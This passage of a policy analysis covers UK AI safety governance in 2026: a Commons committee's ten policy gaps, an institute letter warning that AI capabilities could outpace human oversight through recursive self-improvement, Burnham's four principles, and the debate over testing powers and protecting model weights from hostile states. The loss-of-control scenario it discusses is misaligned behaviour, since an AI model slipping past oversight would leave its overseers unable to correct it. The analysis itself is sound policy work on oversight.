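The day after Narayan's speech, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes three panels. First, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including on how they worked with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials.

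The committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and addressed most of its demands to ministers rather than the institute. It told ministers to protect and strengthen the institute's cooperation with companies and its access to talent. It also wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept.

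Its main argument was that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last is the hardest to secure through goodwill, because the developer makes the final decision on release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy. Its subject was AI safety in general, but closing some of the gaps could also help developers keep out hostile states:

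| Gap | Would closing it protect developers against hostile states? |
| --- | --- |
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Only if the definition covers stolen models |
| No statutory powers of access to models | Not by itself |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Yes, if someone also checks the company's security |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Yes, since a spy can steal a model before its release |
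| No proof of safety before release | Very little |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Yes, if companies must report thefts and attempted thefts |
| No power to stop deployment | No, because a spy can still steal an unreleased model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No, though a state has no need to steal weights that a company publishes |
| Weak liability and redress | Perhaps, if companies had to pay for harm done with stolen models |
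| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Perhaps, because staff could report poor security |

The committee thought no single approach would be enough and proposed five that could work together: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The legal duty could help most against state threats. A developer can foresee that a thief would use its model to attack people, so a broad enough duty would require the developer to protect the model's weights. Criminal penalties would help much less, because a foreign intelligence officer abroad has little reason to fear prosecution in Britain.

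The report's most direct concern about another country was about China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese companies were releasing more models with published weights, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. It expected that systems developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy. The danger here is to the organisations that use the models, rather than theft from developers.

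### The letter of 29 November

On Friday 27 November, someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution, so people couldn't make or update claims online, but payments continued. The following Monday, Burnham told MPs there was no evidence so far that the attackers had taken personal data. He first said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, then said the government was "confirming" it. The first statement was safer because the investigation was still going on. He didn't name a culprit in his account of the attack.

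Burnham also told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no figures, and some of the increase may have come from victims getting better at recognising AI. But his claim is consistent with the "marked rise" the NCSC had reported a few days earlier.

The four-page letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, reached Burnham that weekend, and he had it published the following afternoon. In the two passages he read to MPs, the directors stated as fact that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and said there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement.

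They concluded that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially serious harm, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported a warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

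The institute stands to gain when ministers take the risk it studies seriously. But its directors hedged their main claims heavily, which people seeking money don't usually do, and they had unusually good access to the companies. The letter is best read as an informed judgement that the danger is plausible enough to act on, without a forecast of when it might arrive.

Burnham was less cautious. He told the committee that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The announcement did not convey how unsure the institute was.

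Neither of the passages Burnham read out mentions theft. But if AI does speed up the building of better AI, the weights become more valuable to a hostile state, which could use a stolen model to help develop its successor. The letter expressed fear that oversight was already falling behind, and a hostile state could do this work with no oversight at all.

### Four principles

Burnham set out his response on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. He answered a question from Byrne, who published a transcript of the exchange that day. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records four principles:

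- People should keep control at every level, be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and be able to intervene.
- Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and could work inside the labs.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep their models in the hands of good actors and away from bad ones.

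The idea of placing experts inside the labs was tentative. Burnham said they would be "potentially embedded" there, and his office's written version of the principles left the phrase out. He didn't say the experts would come from the institute, but it is the obvious candidate because he was offering companies its help with independent evaluation.

Embedded experts could see much more than testers who get a finished model a few weeks before launch. They might notice that a company was giving its AI agents too much freedom, or that too many people could copy the weights. Fixing the second problem would help protect the weights from foreign states. However, each expert would also be another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, so the scheme would need strict vetting and limits on what the experts could access.

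The fourth principle comes closest to addressing the security of AI. A company that wants to keep its models away from bad actors has to prevent theft as well as screen its customers. Burnham didn't say this when explaining the principle, and a company could comply with its wording by blocking suspicious accounts.

Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had talked directly to the leading companies, and that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

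Byrne said the principles picked up many of those in the committee's report. The two sets overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, for example. But the committee wanted British laws, while Burnham called for an international agreement, which he hoped the G20 would adopt in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact".

The firm decisions that day were mostly about organisation and money. The Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement didn't give the institute's share. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

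The October ideas about the Bill had made less progress. The government promised to pass the Bill and to table an amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Its summary of the Bill mentioned a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but did not mention near misses or loss of control.

### The argument over the institute's future

MPs, researchers and ministers disagree about whether Britain should force companies to open their models to testing. The case for legal powers has been stronger since September, when the institute lost some of its access for 17 days. Onwurah's letter raised the possibility of new statutory requirements, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to fill the gap. Narayan (2026) told Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions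 under consideration".

The main objection, which Jonathan Reynolds raised in December, is that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. A law might also make developers less candid. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute far more access than an unwilling company would. The government may still be moving towards some compulsion, since Smith reported that its October clause for the Bill would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The two positions could be compatible, because inspecting a company over a security concern is different from testing every model before release.

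A power to test models would do almost nothing to protect developers against state threats. It would help the government understand what a thief had gained, but it would also give more people sensitive access to the models. A power to inspect how a company guards its weights would be much more useful, because the companies with the worst security couldn't refuse. But in practice, British inspectors could fully enforce it only at offices and data centres in Britain.

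The institute need not hold these powers itself. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists discrimination first among the risks it covers, so the new body might take up the work on bias that the institute dropped. It would help protect developers from spies only if its supply-chain rules covered security. A separate regulator would let the institute remain a technical adviser, but companies might still share less with the institute if they thought its findings would go straight to the regulator.

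Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and take on a wider role in AI assurance. Inspect, its free testing software, could become the industry standard. The institute could also help set requirements for firms that check AI systems in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. The government has estimated that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, given the right interventions.

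This would make the institute less vulnerable to another decision in Washington, and it could help a hospital or a power company choose safer products. But ministers would have to widen its remit, and its technical staff could be overstretched. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise the staffing problem and say the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, for example, although it already funds research through the £27 million Alignment Project.

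Most assurance work would protect the organisations that buy AI rather than the developers that build it. Research on verification is the exception. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also recommend it, and the government promised details of its support in the months after October. Tools that prove which model is running on which hardware could reveal tampering, and ways of identifying and tracing AI agents could help a developer spot one that a hostile state had hijacked. Neither would stop an engineer with the right permissions copying a model's weights.

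The remaining option is for the institute to stay a voluntary research partner, which in practice is still the government's policy towards developers. Its October paper on best practice ruled out seeking mandatory requirements, and Burnham's offer to the companies in November was also voluntary. This arrangement has produced good research and unusually deep access, but it leaves the government with no recourse if a company refuses.

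The institute already helps developers a little against state threats by testing their internal monitors and contributing to research on protecting model weights. It could do considerably more if companies invited its staff to look for ways to steal a model as well as ways to misuse one. This would need no new law, but a developer would have to let outsiders see how well it protects its most valuable property, and the American government might have to consent.
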